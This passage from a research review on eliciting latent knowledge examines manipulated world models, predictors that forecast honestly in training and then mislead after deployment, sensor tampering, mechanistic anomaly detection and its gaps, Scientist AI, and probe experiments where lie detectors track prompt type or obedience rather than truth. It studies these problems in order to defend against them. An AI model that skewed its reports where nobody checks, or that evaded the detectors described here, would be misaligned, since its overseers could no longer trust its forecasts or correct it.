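where E stands for that person's expectations, X is any bounded quantity, and Φ is any suitably simple fact about the beliefs of A and C. In other words, the person goes on trusting A whatever they learn about what A and C each believe.

Christiano does not apply this condition to direct translators, but it clearly rules out the 4% answer. Let X be 1 if somebody steals the diamond and 0 otherwise. Suppose the owner learns that the reporter answers 4% and that the hidden process puts the chance at 99%. If the reporter were better informed than the process, the owner would stay at 4%. But an owner who knew that the process had worked out the facts in order to conceal them would move most of the way to 99%. The direct translator therefore fails the condition, even though it accurately reports the predictor's overall belief. A question-answerer that met the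 condition would have to disclose the theft.

A universal question-answerer should also be hard to trick. In the discussion of the post, Christiano imagines a computation that proposes a design for a computer with a hidden back door. If the back door would work, a universal question-answerer knows about it. The guarantee only covers what people should expect, so the computation can still succeed by luck if it relies on an assumption that the question-answerer considers silly but that turns out to be right.

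A commenter objected that an agent's beliefs can't be inferred from its behaviour without first assuming how rational it is, so the interpreter is choosing the beliefs. Christiano's definition does not need a single correct interpretation, because the question-answerer has to do at least as well as all the reasonable ones. It doesn't matter if some of these are far-fetched. An interpreter may attribute to an adding program opinions about which sums would please God, but the program does no computation that would make those opinions accurate, so the question-answerer can easily improve on them.

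The harder problem is recognising knowledge in an unfamiliar form. Christiano describes a program that simulates, atom by atom, a room containing two people, Alice and Bob. The simulation implies a lot about Alice and Bob, but a question-answerer can use it only after finding a "bridging" hypothesis that connects facts about atoms to facts about people. He hopes finding this hypothesis is not much harder than finding the physics. The same difficulty would arise with a civilisation that evolved inside a hypothesis, since its knowledge of the vault would be spread across the particles or cells of its own world.

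So Christiano's reason for optimism holds for a hidden process, but only if the question-answerer covers the knowledge of every part of the model. He has acknowledged that a process that gives true answers to earn trust, and means to exploit that trust later, is a hard case because its outputs do not show what is going on inside it. The overseer needs to understand only the facts the process knows, not everything it does.

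### A predictor that thinks it is in a simulation

If a predictor believes it is in a simulation, that suspicion is part of its overall belief rather than a hidden process to uncover, so a direct translator could report it. Whether it would depends on what people ask and what their words mean.

Suppose the predictor assigns a 90% probability to being in a simulation, and a 99% probability to there being a diamond on the pedestal, whether or not it is in one. The owner asks whether a real diamond is producing the camera image. The honest answer is 99% if simulated diamonds count as real and about 10% if they don't, and the lower figure would alert the owner. But a reporter that used the stricter meaning would give the same low figure for every scene, including all the training scenes in which people could see the diamond and had labelled the answer "yes". Training would penalise it on each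 of those scenes, so any direct translator that emerged from training would probably count simulated diamonds as real.

That is arguably the correct translation. Christiano and colleagues compare an accurate but unfamiliar world model to computer code received from aliens who are simulating our universe. People studying the code would look for the parts that correspond to everyday things, and the right correspondence might be obvious once they found it. They would not conclude that diamonds had never existed. On this view, a question about the diamond is not about the simulation.

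Asking what caused the data might reveal more. Christiano and colleagues list alternatives to the ordinary explanation, one of which is that the data do not come from the camera. If, in the predictor's world model, somebody is writing the footage directly and there is no vault behind it, an honest reporter has to deny that a camera recorded it. The reporter can honestly give the ordinary explanation if the world model instead includes a simulation containing a complete vault with a working camera.

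The owner can also ask about the past. Christiano and colleagues consider an AI that has to put a strawberry on a plate. It may be unclear whether something the AI assembled from atoms is a strawberry, so they suggest asking repeatedly where it came from. An ordinary strawberry came from a plant, which grew from the seed of another strawberry, and so on back to a plant that existed before the AI did anything unusual. The first answer would expose an artificial strawberry, because it didn't come from a plant.

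The same method would expose some beliefs that the world is a simulation, but not others. Suppose the predictor models the world as a simulation that began an hour ago from a copy of the real world. In that model, the diamond was on the pedestal at the start only because somebody included it in the copy, so an honest reporter cannot explain its presence by saying that it has been there since yesterday. But if the predictor models the simulation as running since the beginning of the universe, every step in the diamond's history has its ordinary explanation.

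Expected interference is also easy to miss when it affects something people regard as random. In another example from Christiano and colleagues, Alice asks Bob for a random number from 1 to 10, and he says 7 because tiny machines in his brain have influenced a neuron. They would accept "randomness" as the explanation, but they would not accept "he learned it at school" if the machines had made him name Paris as the capital of France. By the same standard, if the predictor expected the simulation's operators to decide which night a thief comes, a reporter could attribute the timing to chance.

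The owner could ask whether the observations come from a simulation, but nobody can check the answer when training the reporter. If people label the answer "no" throughout training, they penalise a direct translator whose predictor believes otherwise and reward a human simulator. If they leave the question out, they have to hope that honesty generalises to it. A wrong answer might not even count as a failure under the Alignment Research Center's tests for knowledge, which require the fact to have observable effects that people roughly understand.

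Christiano's argument does better here than these difficulties suggest, because the belief is in the model and the right question would bring it out. The owner might then be able to work around it. Suppose the predictor still gives 90% to a simulation, and thinks that its operators would keep the diamond safe, with only a 1% chance of theft. In the ordinary world it puts the chance at 99%. Its overall probability of theft is

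(0.9 × 1%) + (0.1 × 99%) ≈ 11%

If the owner asks how likely theft is assuming there is no simulation, an honest reporter would answer 99%. This requires a predictor that can answer conditional questions, and Christiano and colleagues are not sure it is reasonable to expect that. The owner must also think to add the condition.

### A false belief with nothing truer behind it

A predictor could produce a skewed forecast without representing the truth. The agents behind a manipulative hypothesis could decide in advance to forecast safety whenever no inspection will follow, without working out what happens to the diamond. Or gradient descent might remove a process that calculated when to mislead, but keep the misleading forecasts it had learned to give. Both possibilities are conjectural. If the predictor skewed its forecasts in either of these ways and contained no sound hypothesis, no part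 of it would represent the theft. A direct translator would answer that the diamond was safe, and further questions would not produce a better answer.

Christiano's argument from strange abilities doesn't help with this, since the habit requires no special ability when it operates. Ascription universality doesn't help either, because the predictor did no work to find out about the theft, so a universal question-answerer has nothing to match. The question-answerer doesn't have to repeat the false belief, but it will report the theft only if people and their AI assistants can discover it independently.

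An honest reporter might still repeat what a manipulated world model believes, because the method that produced the belief has a good record. *Towards formalizing universality* requires a question-answerer to take opaque methods seriously if they have worked well in the past. For instance, an image classifier may rely on a curve that tends to appear in pictures of dogs. If its labels keep turning out right, an outsider has reason to trust its label for a new picture, even without understanding why the curve matters. But a predictor that is wrong only in cases nobody checks will have an equally good record.

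According to Christiano, a careful reasoner can trust a process with such a record on new claims if "it outputs true statements" was more probable to begin with than "it outputs true statements only where I can check". A reader replied that the second description might still have a probability of nearly 50%, far too high for a system that relied on such judgements many times. Christiano asked where that figure came from, and added that a process of the second kind is catastrophic only if it also works to make the system fail.

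The malign-prior argument makes the reader's worry more serious. If a program can switch to lying without being any longer, simplicity gives little reason to prefer the description that treats it as trustworthy. The person judging the predictor then has the same problem that the predictor had with its hypotheses.

Christiano's reply suggests that a habit is less dangerous than a hidden process. A habit cannot design a plan that fools the camera, so something else would have to find one. If the planner picks a bad plan because of the false forecast, the camera will most likely show an empty pedestal, and the owner will lose the diamond but learn that the predictor was wrong.

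### The Matrix, the child AI and the planner

Even an unmanipulated predictor can lack the belief that an honest reporter would need. *Is ELK enough?*, a post based on joint work with Alex Flint, John Wentworth and Rob Miles, describes plans that "go into the matrix". Such a plan tampers with every sensor in a way that the sensors cannot detect, and feeds them what they would have recorded if the SmartVault had done nothing. After that, anything may happen as long as it does not undo the tampering.

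Even a direct translator could answer "yes" if somebody then steals the diamond. Once the sensors are cut off for good, the physical diamond has no further effect on the footage. An efficient predictor could stop tracking it and use the same variable for the diamond in the fake footage, which behaves as the real one would have if left alone. The model then contains only one diamond, and the honest answer is "yes" whatever happens to the physical one. The post argues only that such a predictor is possible, would be slightly more efficient, and would forecast perfectly, not that real predictors are likely to work this way.

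The predictor can take this shortcut only because it has information that the tampering is permanent. The owner can therefore ask whether anyone has tampered with the sensors and reject the plan if the answer is yes.

The post then describes a plan that builds a "child AI" smarter than the predictor. The predictor can tell that the footage will look normal without knowing what the child will do, much as an amateur playing chess against Magnus Carlsen can predict the result without knowing his next move. A lazy predictor might stop tracking the world once the child exists, and never work out whether the child tampers with the sensors. The owner would have to ask whether the plan creates an AI that could tamper with them. Each new kind of plan may call for a less direct question than the one before, and the owner has to think of every such question to be sure the diamond is safe.

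The regress may be shorter than it looks, because asking about tampering is close to asking why the camera shows what it does, the question Christiano and colleagues care about most. In the child AI case, an honest reporter would say that the predictor forecasts normal footage because the child will keep it normal, which is not the usual explanation for a picture of a diamond. One general question about causes could then cover both plans, but only if the reporter could draw on information about why the predictor took the shortcut, and not just on the single diamond variable that remains afterwards.

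A commenter on the post accepted that an AI may give false answers about things it does not know, but asked how this could lead to disaster, since an AI cannot use information it lacks to betray its owners. The post's author answered that the planner may be a separate system from the predictor, and could prepare a betrayal that the predictor does not foresee.

The commenter pictured a different design, in which the predictor, planner and reporter are small heads on one large network. Nearly all the relevant knowledge would be in the shared layers, where the reporter could read it. As a further safeguard, developers could give the reporter the planner's weights and activations. The author conceded that the examples would not really apply to such a system, and said the post instead showed that ELK is hard when the reporter has no access to the planner. The problem statement does not mention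 that the reporter needs this access, but Christiano and colleagues come close in a footnote, where they write that a realistic planner might include learned models of its own and that they would care about ELK for each of them.

Another participant asked why the commenter imagined a shared network, when the simplest planner would search action sequences by brute force and use the reporter to grade plans. The commenter replied that a separate planner seemed doomed in the worst case, because it knows how and why it chose a plan and the predictor does not. Similarly, plagiarism is easy to commit but hard to detect from the finished text. This reply applies to a planner that reasons. A brute-force search has no such knowledge, though it may still find by chance a plan whose dangers the predictor has missed.

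The participant then asked why a planner that selects plans based on the reporter's answers would face any pressure to choose a secretly bad one. The commenter had instead meant for the reporter to be used during the planner's training. The planner proposes actions, human raters question the reporter about the likely consequences, and their ratings become the training signal. Having the reporter share a network with the planner would help the raters if the planner were the only possible source of deception. But if a manipulative hypothesis had skewed the forecasts behind the reporter's answers, the raters would reward plans that the skewed forecasts made look safe, and the planner would learn to propose more of them.

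## Which proposals try to handle a manipulated predictor, and do they work?

An honest reporter still passes skewed forecasts on to whoever relies on them, so a remedy for a malign world model has to change the predictor itself. This makes it harder to meet the Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) requirement that a solution use about the same resources as the original predictor and perform about as well.

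Christiano and colleagues allow builders to change the predictor, either by training the whole system on a modified loss or by training the ordinary predictor first and then fine-tuning it. Ideally, the extra computation should grow more slowly than the computation the predictor itself needs.

How demanding this constraint is depends on what the manipulative part contributes to the predictions. In case B of the theft example, the two hypotheses agreed about a million observations, so a predictor without the manipulative one would have scored just as well. A learned optimizer that forecasts better than the rest of the network is harder to give up, because the developers have to get the same skill elsewhere without using many more resources.

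### Could a penalty choose the world model too?

ARC hoped that penalties designed for reporters would also work against deceptive agents. If they do, a penalty might also favour a benign world model over a malign one that forecasts equally well. This is only an analogy, and some penalties apply to world models better than others.

A penalty on complexity favours the manipulative hypothesis in case B, where that hypothesis is the shorter one. A penalty on computation time works better against a hypothesis that simulates a whole civilisation, but it has less effect on a learned optimizer, which may need only a quick check for some sign that nobody will verify the forecast. Penalising a reporter for reading "downstream" parts of the predictor doesn't help, because it compares two ways of reading the same predictor.

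Consistency checks look more promising. Suppose a manipulative hypothesis skews its forecasts only where no inspection will follow. The developers ask about the same plan twice, once with an inspector's visit afterwards and once without. In case B, the predictor would put the probability of theft at 99% with the visit and 4% without it. If the thief doesn't know about the visit, it can't affect the chance of theft, so it can't explain the gap. The agents behind the hypothesis could avoid the gap by forecasting that the vault will be safe both times, but the hypothesis would then lose weight whenever an inspector came and found the vault empty. They might still take that risk if they expected the developers never to send an inspector.

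### ARC's three ideas for learned optimizers

Christiano and colleagues sketch three ways to extend a solution to predictors that contain learned optimizers. The most ambitious uses imitative generalization, which searches for the change to people's model of the world that would let them forecast best. Their example is Cakey, an AI that learns to bake delicious cakes and eventually seizes power to make people give every cake top marks. They would like to obtain Cakey's skills and knowledge without training Cakey, and let people use them with the help of AI assistants. In the same way, people might obtain what a manipulated predictor knows about vaults without the process that skews its forecasts. The search also penalises changes that people find improbable, so it partly replaces the network's prior with a human one, under which manipulators in another universe would presumably start with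 little weight. But the most useful change might be an instruction to run some opaque program, which could itself contain a manipulator. Christiano and colleagues would apply ELK to that program, but an honest report of its beliefs would again be only as accurate as those beliefs. Putting the knowledge into a form that people can use may also take more resources than letting gradient descent build it into an agent.

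Another idea is to ask the model for a *certificate*, or evidence that its answer is good. Suppose developers solve ELK for simple predictors by finding the fastest reporter that answers a broad range of questions well. Being the fastest is then evidence that the reporter is honest. If the predictor has trained a smaller model inside itself, the developers can't easily run this search on the inner model, so they ask the predictor to run it and show the result. Christiano and colleagues call this plausible but see huge uncertainties. If the predictor has been manipulated, the certificate could show that the reporter has faithfully translated the inner model's belief that the diamond is safe, but not that the belief is sound.

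The remaining idea is to do nothing special and hope that whatever makes the outer reporter honest also makes inner reporters honest. For example, a penalty that makes the outer reporter read the most upstream parts of the predictor might also push an inner reporter to read the most upstream parts of the inner model. The researchers do not find this particularly plausible for any of the penalties they considered. With the upstream penalty, searching for an inner reporter takes far more computation than producing the reporter's final answer, so a penalty on total computation falls mostly on the search. Even if the idea worked, each honest inner reporter would be attached to a model that might be manipulated.

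ARC also asked whether these ideas would leave an AI motivated to align any new kind of AI it designed. ARC thought imitative generalization clearly would, but was unsure about the other two.

### Flagging forecasts made for unusual reasons

During 2022, ARC moved almost all its effort to *mechanistic anomaly detection*, which looks for cases where a model produces a familiar output in an unfamiliar way. The developers start with situations where the diamond appears safe and they are confident it is. In the predicted footage of these situations, millions of pixels form a diamond, several cameras show it from matching angles, and it hardly changes from frame to frame. The developers look for an explanation of how the predictor's weights produce this specific pattern. In a predictor that models physics, the explanation might be that the cameras record light reflected from a stable arrangement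 of atoms.

When a new plan also leads to footage of a safe diamond, the developers test whether the same explanation applies. If a robber will swap the diamond for a fake between two frames, the picture stays the same but the arrangement of atoms changes, so the explanation fails. The Alignment Research Center points out that it fails even if the fake matches the diamond atom for atom, because the picture then stays the same due to the robber's skill rather than the stability of matter.

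A real network may have thousands of overlapping reasons for predicting a safe diamond, and some of the trusted situations may involve tampering. ARC therefore proposes accepting a new forecast only if it is explained by every set of reasons that could be the full list of good ones. If the developers believe that bad reasons account for at most a share ε of the trusted forecasts, any set that accounts for at least 1 − ε of them could be that list.

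For example, let three reasons account for 90%, 9.5% and 0.5% of the trusted forecasts, and let ε be 1%. Every set that covers 99% must include the two larger reasons, so forecasts that rest on either of them pass. Those two alone cover 99.5%, so a forecast that rests on the smallest reason raises an alarm. The rule can also flag harmless forecasts. If a billion equally common mechanisms keep objects stable in the predictor's model, and ε is one in a billion, a forecast that depends on any single one of them raises an alarm.

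### Is a manipulator's deviation a different reason?

ARC expects the method to cover manipulated predictors too. It describes a model that wants paperclips and forecasts accurately in training in order to survive. During training, its forecasts vary with its beliefs about the world, while its decision to be honest stays fixed. Once deployed, it gives false answers to help a robot rebellion, and its forecasts vary with its strategy. ARC hopes a detector could tell these mechanisms apart. It makes the same claim about a predictor that believes it is in a simulation and expects the simulators to interfere at a key moment. The developers could then shut the system down and retrain it on the case the detector flagged, though ARC notes that this may not be enough if even a temporary shutdown would be catastrophic.

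If this alarm worked, it might catch even a predictor that has learned to give falsely reassuring forecasts without representing the theft at all. No honest reporter could do that, because a reporter can only report the truth if some part of the predictor represents it. The alarm only has to detect a difference in how the forecast was produced.

But the answer depends on how finely the explanation divides the predictor's computation. In case B, the manipulative hypothesis has 97% of the weight in every forecast, including the trusted ones. If each hypothesis counts as one reason, every set of reasons that covers 99% of the trusted forecasts must include the manipulative one, so the false forecast passes. To catch it, the explanation has to separate the part of that hypothesis that works out what the camera will show from the part that works out what would mislead the owner.

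David Matolcsi, a theoretical researcher at ARC until January 2025, is not convinced that anyone can draw this line in the right place. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection*, Matolcsi (2025) writes that if an AI behaves well in training to gain power and later betrays its developers to gain power, it has arguably acted for its usual reason both times. It may also have taken small subversive steps throughout training, in which case the betrayal is not entirely new. A narrower definition of the usual reason would catch the betrayal but also cause more false alarms.

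The Alignment Research Center had itself raised the problem of false alarms. If nobody tried to steal the diamond in the trusted situations, a defence that really stops a thief is a new reason for the diamond to appear safe. In Matolcsi's example, a thief sends nanobots to grab the diamond, the AI's own nanobots shoot them down, and the diamond drops back into place. It is hard to see how a detector could treat this as normal and still flag tampering. Matolcsi suspects that even an unfamiliar type of drill would set off the alarm, while former colleagues expected that only much stranger events would. Neither side can show it is right, because nobody has a working algorithm.

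ARC has suggested using several sensors to distinguish clever defences from tampering. A camera and a pressure plate both respond to the diamond, so on a quiet night, or after a successful defence, their readings agree because the diamond is there. To produce the same readings, a thief has to tamper with each sensor separately. The detector would approve a forecast only if the diamond's presence explains why the readings agree.

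A later proposal tests for tampering by deleting half the steps of a plan and checking whether the cameras still agree. If the plan was honest, the thief may succeed, but the cameras will still agree. Half of a tampering plan might fool one camera and leave another showing an empty pedestal. Matolcsi likes the idea but finds gaps in it. An AI could hire people to do the tampering, and deleting half of that plan may not make the cameras disagree. An honest AI could also fail the test if the thief attacks the cameras, because half of its defence would protect only some of them.

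The test is also vulnerable to a manipulated predictor, because it relies on forecasts about incomplete plans that nobody will carry out. A manipulative hypothesis could make all these forecasts look coherent without losing any weight in the predictor.

ARC also studied an easier problem, in which developers have a slow model they trust and a fast one they don't. An anomaly is any case where the two would answer differently, and the task is to notice it without running the slow model. Matolcsi is pessimistic even about this. For example, the slow model might choose chess moves by examining every possible continuation, while the fast one is a strong neural network. They would often choose the same move, but Matolcsi cannot imagine matching the network's activations to parts of an exhaustive search to notice when the network plays badly on purpose.

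Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) ran a partial test in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, training detectors on models' internal features. The detectors did well on some tasks, but none was effective across all models and tasks.

### Does the search for explanations need a benign prior of its own?

Anomaly detection needs an automatic way to find explanations, and Matolcsi's *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* (2025) argues that the plan may fail at this step. Some of a network's behavior has no explanation inside the network. The language model GPT-2 follows "Barack" with "Obama" because its training text did. A search for explanations has to accept such facts as given, or it will waste effort trying to explain them through American political history. But if it also accepts as given that the model behaves nicely when asked to, it will never uncover a hidden motive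 for that behavior.

In the discussion, a commenter replied that ordinary training already solves a similar problem, since a network learns which facts to memorise and which to derive from something deeper without being told. Matolcsi answered that a preference for simplicity may explain this but doesn't necessarily get rid of scheming. The search for explanations would need a "non-malign prior", and Matolcsi did not see where one would come from. The tool for finding manipulative hypotheses might therefore need protection from the same bias that allowed them to arise.

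A 2026 reply, evidently from Christiano, says that ARC no longer treats facts about a computation as brute facts. ARC now aims to explain everything in a purely computational system, and accepts facts as given only when they describe the outside data. The reply argues that "the model always behaves nicely" could not be accepted as such a fact because it is about as complicated as the model itself, so a learner that prefers simple facts would choose something like "'Obama' follows 'Barack'" instead.

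This answers the worry about brute facts well, but it covers less of the malign-prior problem. A preference for simple accounts of the data gave the manipulative hypothesis its 32-to-1 lead. If ARC's method learns about the outside world by looking for simple facts, that part of the method could favour manipulators too.

### Where ARC's research stands in 2026

Anomaly detection is now an optional part of the Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) plan. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026) reports that nobody has stated the hope behind it as a mathematically well-defined conjecture, and that the work is "mostly on the back burner". Its author expects that a working version would solve both deceptive alignment and reward hacking (earning a high score by unintended means), but cannot say how it would work.

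The main effort goes into estimating how often a model will do something catastrophic by analysing its weights, and then training the model to lower the estimate. ARC wants these estimates to be *mechanistic*, which roughly means never assuming that unexamined behaviour resembles examined behaviour. The post illustrates the difference by estimating an average score for the whole numbers up to 2³⁰, where a number scores +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number. If 1,000 of the numbers are checked and their scores total +40, sampling gives an estimate of 40/1,000, or 0.04. A mechanistic estimator starts by assuming that the scores balance out and are unrelated to one another. It counts the +40 but expects a total of zero from the unchecked numbers, so its estimate is 40/2³⁰, or about 0.00000004.

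Sampling assumes that a hypothesis's unchecked forecasts are as reliable as its checked ones, so it can lead people to trust a manipulative hypothesis. A successful mechanistic estimator would not rely on this assumption. ARC has an algorithm that beats sampling on average for simple networks with random weights. Trained networks are harder because they contain structure. ARC plans to record that structure as training adds it, because how a finished network works could in principle be hidden.

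ARC has spent little time on two parts of the plan that matter especially for a malign world model: defining the behaviour to reward and handling real-world data. Analysing the weights can reveal that the predictor will forecast a safe diamond, but developers also need some account of the vault to tell that the forecast is false. As for real-world data, ARC is willing to learn about the world from samples because it assumes that nothing has shaped nature to fool people, whereas training may have shaped a model's weights to do so. This assumption is reasonable, but a predictor abandons it when it infers that simulators are producing its data.

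Christiano returned to lead ARC in 2026. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), he gives it about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. He thinks it very likely that everything a neural network does has a good explanation, but gives less than even odds that finding these explanations is tractable. He still believes they would help developers define a loss that depends on what caused an observation, such as whether a camera shows a diamond because the diamond is there or because the camera was rigged. ARC has done little work on this recently because he expects the bottleneck to be finding explanations at all.

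### Acting only when the leading hypotheses agree

A predictor that keeps several hypotheses could hold back when they disagree, instead of averaging them. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022) develop this idea in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* for a system that learns to act as a human demonstrator would. The system ranks its hypotheses by weight and keeps the nth one if

wₙ ≥ α × (w₁ + … + wₙ)

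where α is a small threshold that the developers choose. It then gives each action the lowest probability that any of the remaining hypotheses gives it. These minimums usually add up to less than one, and with the leftover probability the system asks the demonstrator to act instead.

The same rule can be adapted to the theft example. The manipulative hypothesis has a weight of 97% and the sound one 3%, so both pass a threshold of 1%. They put the probability of theft at 1% and 99% respectively, so the lowest probability is 1% for "theft" and also 1% for "no theft". The remaining 98% is the probability of requesting an inspection, so the owner is rarely reassured. Averaging the two hypotheses instead gave the owner a false 4% probability of theft.

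Once inspectors have found the vault empty twice, the weight of the manipulative hypothesis is below the threshold, and the hypothesis no longer has any influence.

In this example, the rule works only if it compares what the hypotheses imply about the diamond, because they predict the same footage. To make that comparison, the developers would need an honest reporter for each hypothesis. If the reporters were human simulators, both would give theft a probability of 1%, and the predictor would not ask.

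The threshold must also be low enough to keep the sound hypothesis. A five-bit disadvantage allows a threshold of up to 3%, but Mark Xu roughly estimated that manipulators gain an advantage of 30 to 40 bits by concentrating on important decisions. At 40 bits, the sound hypothesis would have less than a trillionth of the weight. With a threshold that low, as many as a trillion hypotheses could survive, and any one of them could force the predictor to ask. The number of survivors is never more than 1/α, because the hypotheses ranked above the nth each weigh at least as much as it does.

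Manipulative hypotheses would lose weight in each dispute that somebody could check. If they gave the actual outcome a 1% chance and a rival hypothesis gave it 99%, they would lose about 6.6 bits relative to the rival, so six such checks would nearly wipe out a 40-bit lead. But nobody can settle a dispute about whether a plan is lethal by trying it, so a manipulative hypothesis could block good plans indefinitely, though that is still much better than approving a lethal one.

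Cohen, Hutter and Nanda prove that events which would have been unlikely with the demonstrator in charge remain unlikely with their system in charge, and that requests for help become rare. The proof assumes that one of the hypotheses describes the demonstrator correctly. An ordinary neural network does not keep a list of weighted hypotheses, so developers would have to approximate the method, perhaps by training several networks. This would multiply the training compute, which ARC's constraint rules out. And if the networks shared an inductive bias that favours manipulators, they might all make the same false forecast.

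### Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who founded the non-profit LawZero, wants to build a predictor that has no goals. In *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, he compares this "Scientist AI" to the laws of physics, which do not prefer one outcome to another. People could use its forecasts as a guardrail that blocks an untrusted agent's dangerous actions.

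Scientist AI would express its explanations as statements in ordinary language. A neural network is trained to estimate the Bayesian posterior probability of a statement, given some context and all the data. People could ask about facts nobody has observed, relying on the network's grasp of language to generalise from the statements it has seen. Bengio would also relabel the training data so that every statement in it is true. A proved theorem would be recorded as a fact, while for a doubtful post the recorded fact would be that somebody wrote it. Users who phrase their questions in the form reserved for facts should then get what the system believes rather than what a person would say.

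This is mainly a defence against a dishonest reporter, and Bengio says it does not fully solve ELK because the system might know something and still answer "unknown". Bengio argues that, given enough data and computation, the system's confident answers will still be trustworthy. He considers this sufficient for safety because people can refuse any action unless the system confidently answers that it is safe. For uncertain events, people would ask whether the probability lies in a given range, since that question has a true or false answer.

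The argument relies on the network generalising cautiously. If it learned to call a statement true whenever a careful person would consider it proved, it would be confidently wrong about any trick that person could not imagine. Bengio himself worries mainly that the meaning of the statements might drift during training, which he cannot completely rule out. He suggests testing whether the system uses words as an ordinary language model does.

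The first of Bengio's two arguments that the predictor itself will not become a manipulator is about incentives. Training must not reward the network for influencing the world, so it should involve no two-way interaction with the world and no credit for reducing errors after deployment. This removes one way for the network to develop goals. But a manipulative hypothesis gains weight from accurate forecasts alone, even if training never rewards influence.

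The second argument is about how rare such predictors are. In the board game Go, perhaps one move in 100 is good enough against a reasonable opponent, and a game takes about 100 such moves. A random player's chance of finding them all is

(1/100)¹⁰⁰ = 10⁻²⁰⁰

Bengio reasons that predictors that skilfully skew their forecasts towards a goal are rare among all possible predictors, so training is very unlikely to produce one by chance.

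This argument gives every predictor equal weight, which a prior may not do. Choosing 100 good moves one at a time takes about 664 bits, but a program that searches for good moves can produce them for any number of games without getting longer. ARC observes, in the same post that explains mechanistic estimates, that the rules of some board games, a learning algorithm and a random seed are in principle enough to specify AlphaZero, a powerful game-playing network. Goal-directed behaviour can therefore be rare among all behaviours and still have the short description that the malign-prior argument depends on.

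Bengio assumes that somebody supplies a fairly flat, uninformed prior. If the prior favours manipulators by 32 to 1, as in case B, even perfect training reproduces the problem. The posterior probability of theft is then 4%. When the owner asks whether that probability lies between 3% and 5%, Scientist AI correctly answers "true", and a guardrail that blocks plans with a theft probability above 5% allows this plan.

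Stating explanations in language might make the prior easier to repair, because people could read a statement such as "simulators are producing this footage" and give it a low prior. They can't do that with an unlabelled program. They would still have to recognise every such statement, including those that imply manipulation without mentioning it.

### What each proposal covers

The middle columns of this table give what researchers claim or hope for their proposals, and the last column gives what they or others have shown.

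| Proposal | Dishonest reporter | Malign world model | Shown so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalties on the reporter | Might favour the direct translator | Similar penalties might work against deceptive agents | Counterexamples to the simple versions |
| Imitative generalization | People could apply ELK to inner models directly | People could learn what an agent knows without training the agent | An informal sketch |
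| Certificates | Might extend ELK to inner models | No specific claim | An informal sketch |
| Doing nothing extra | Might work if a solution carries inward, though ARC is sceptical | No specific claim | An informal sketch |
| Mechanistic anomaly detection | Would flag tampering | Would flag deceptive agents and predictors that expect simulators to interfere | No general algorithm, and detectors that work only on some tasks |
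| Mechanistic estimates of catastrophe | Would help detect rare deception | Would allow training against deceptive alignment | Better than sampling on average for simple random networks |
| Agreement among hypotheses | No specific claim | Would keep events unlikely if the demonstrator would rarely cause them | A proof for an idealised learner that has a correct hypothesis |
| Scientist AI | Confident answers would be trustworthy, though the system may withhold knowledge | Goal-directed predictors would be very unlikely to arise | Theoretical arguments that assume a flat prior and ample data |

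## What have experiments on language models shown about each failure?

Researchers have studied both failures in language models by creating them on purpose. To study dishonest reporting, they train a model to give wrong answers to questions it can answer correctly, then try to recover the right answers from its internal state. To study false beliefs, they train a falsehood into a model and examine how firmly the model holds it. The experimenters can score their methods because, unlike the owners of a SmartVault, they know the right answers throughout.

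### Probes on "quirky" models

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (Mallen, Brumley and colleagues, 2023) describes 96 "quirky" models, made by fine-tuning eight language models separately on each of 12 sets of two-choice questions. A quirky model answers correctly if the prompt contains the name Alice and makes a particular mistake if it contains the name Bob. In addition questions, for example, the mistake is to accept a sum whose first digit is one too high.

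The reporter in this experiment is a *linear probe*. While a model processes text, each of its layers produces a list of numbers called activations. The probe multiplies each activation h by a learned weight w and adds up the results:

score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + wₙhₙ + b

A high score means "true". Mallen and colleagues trained probes only on Alice's easiest questions, then tested them on Bob's hardest. They measured success by AUROC, the chance that a probe scores a randomly chosen true statement above a randomly chosen false one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1. A probe trained to match Bob's wrong answers scored 0.53, and one trained on correct answers in Alice's prompts scored 0.87 on her hard questions. The best of the probes under test scored 0.79 on Bob's, so it recovered about three quarters of the gap:

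(0.79 − 0.53) ÷ (0.87 − 0.53) ≈ 0.75

When the probes did not also have to cope with harder questions, the best one recovered 89%.

On Alice's questions, the correct answer is also the answer the model is about to give. A probe trained on these questions could learn to read either one, and its training score would not show which. This is a small version of the problem that a direct translator and a human simulator can score equally well in training. On Bob's prompts, probes in the middle layers usually still reported the correct answer, but those in later layers sometimes reported Bob's answer instead. Mallen and colleagues therefore chose the earliest layer that was nearly as informative as the best one. Their success mildly supports the builder's idea of penalising reporters that read "downstream".

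The result weakened when Mallen and colleagues varied the wording of the prompts for one model, with average recovery across their probing methods falling from 63% to 41%. The "hard" questions involve larger numbers or less famous cities, and people can still check the answers. A linear probe is also too simple to contain a model of how a person reasons, so it could hardly have become the human simulator that Christiano and colleagues fear. Mallen and colleagues also built an anomaly detector that separated Bob's answers from Alice's with an AUROC of about 0.95, though later tests by Johnston and colleagues gave less consistent results.

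### What a probe may track instead of truth

Later experiments have found many situations in which probes fail. To find out why, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues had three language models play characters such as a flat-earther and a medieval physician (*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, 2026). An answer counted as a lie if it contradicted what the same model says as an ordinary assistant. Most of the earlier probes tested on Llama 3.3 70B, a widely used open model, scored between 0.86 and 0.94.

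But every honest answer came after an ordinary prompt and every false one after a prompt that assigned the model a character, so a probe could do well just by detecting the type of prompt. When the researchers put both kinds of answer after the same character prompt, one probe's score fell from 0.86 to 0.44 and another's from 0.90 to 0.33, both worse than guessing.

In another of their tests, the instruction is to give the sum of 7 and 6 in square brackets. The correct answer, "(13)", disobeys the instruction, while a wrong answer, "[11]", follows it. All but one of the earlier probes tended to rate wrong answers that followed the instruction as more truthful than correct answers that didn't, and the exception gave reversed results in other tests. In the data used to train these probes, honest answers had usually followed instructions too, so a probe could score well by learning to detect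 obedience.

von Klinski and colleagues trained a new probe on extra examples in which the prompt demands a wrong answer. It scored 0.98 with the shared character prompts and passed all the tests for such confusions. They doubt that they have found every confusion, because on another model an earlier probe passed those tests almost perfectly and still scored only 0.17 with the shared prompts. Their remedy also needs examples in which truth and obedience come apart, with correct labels. For a trick that no person understands, nobody can supply the label.

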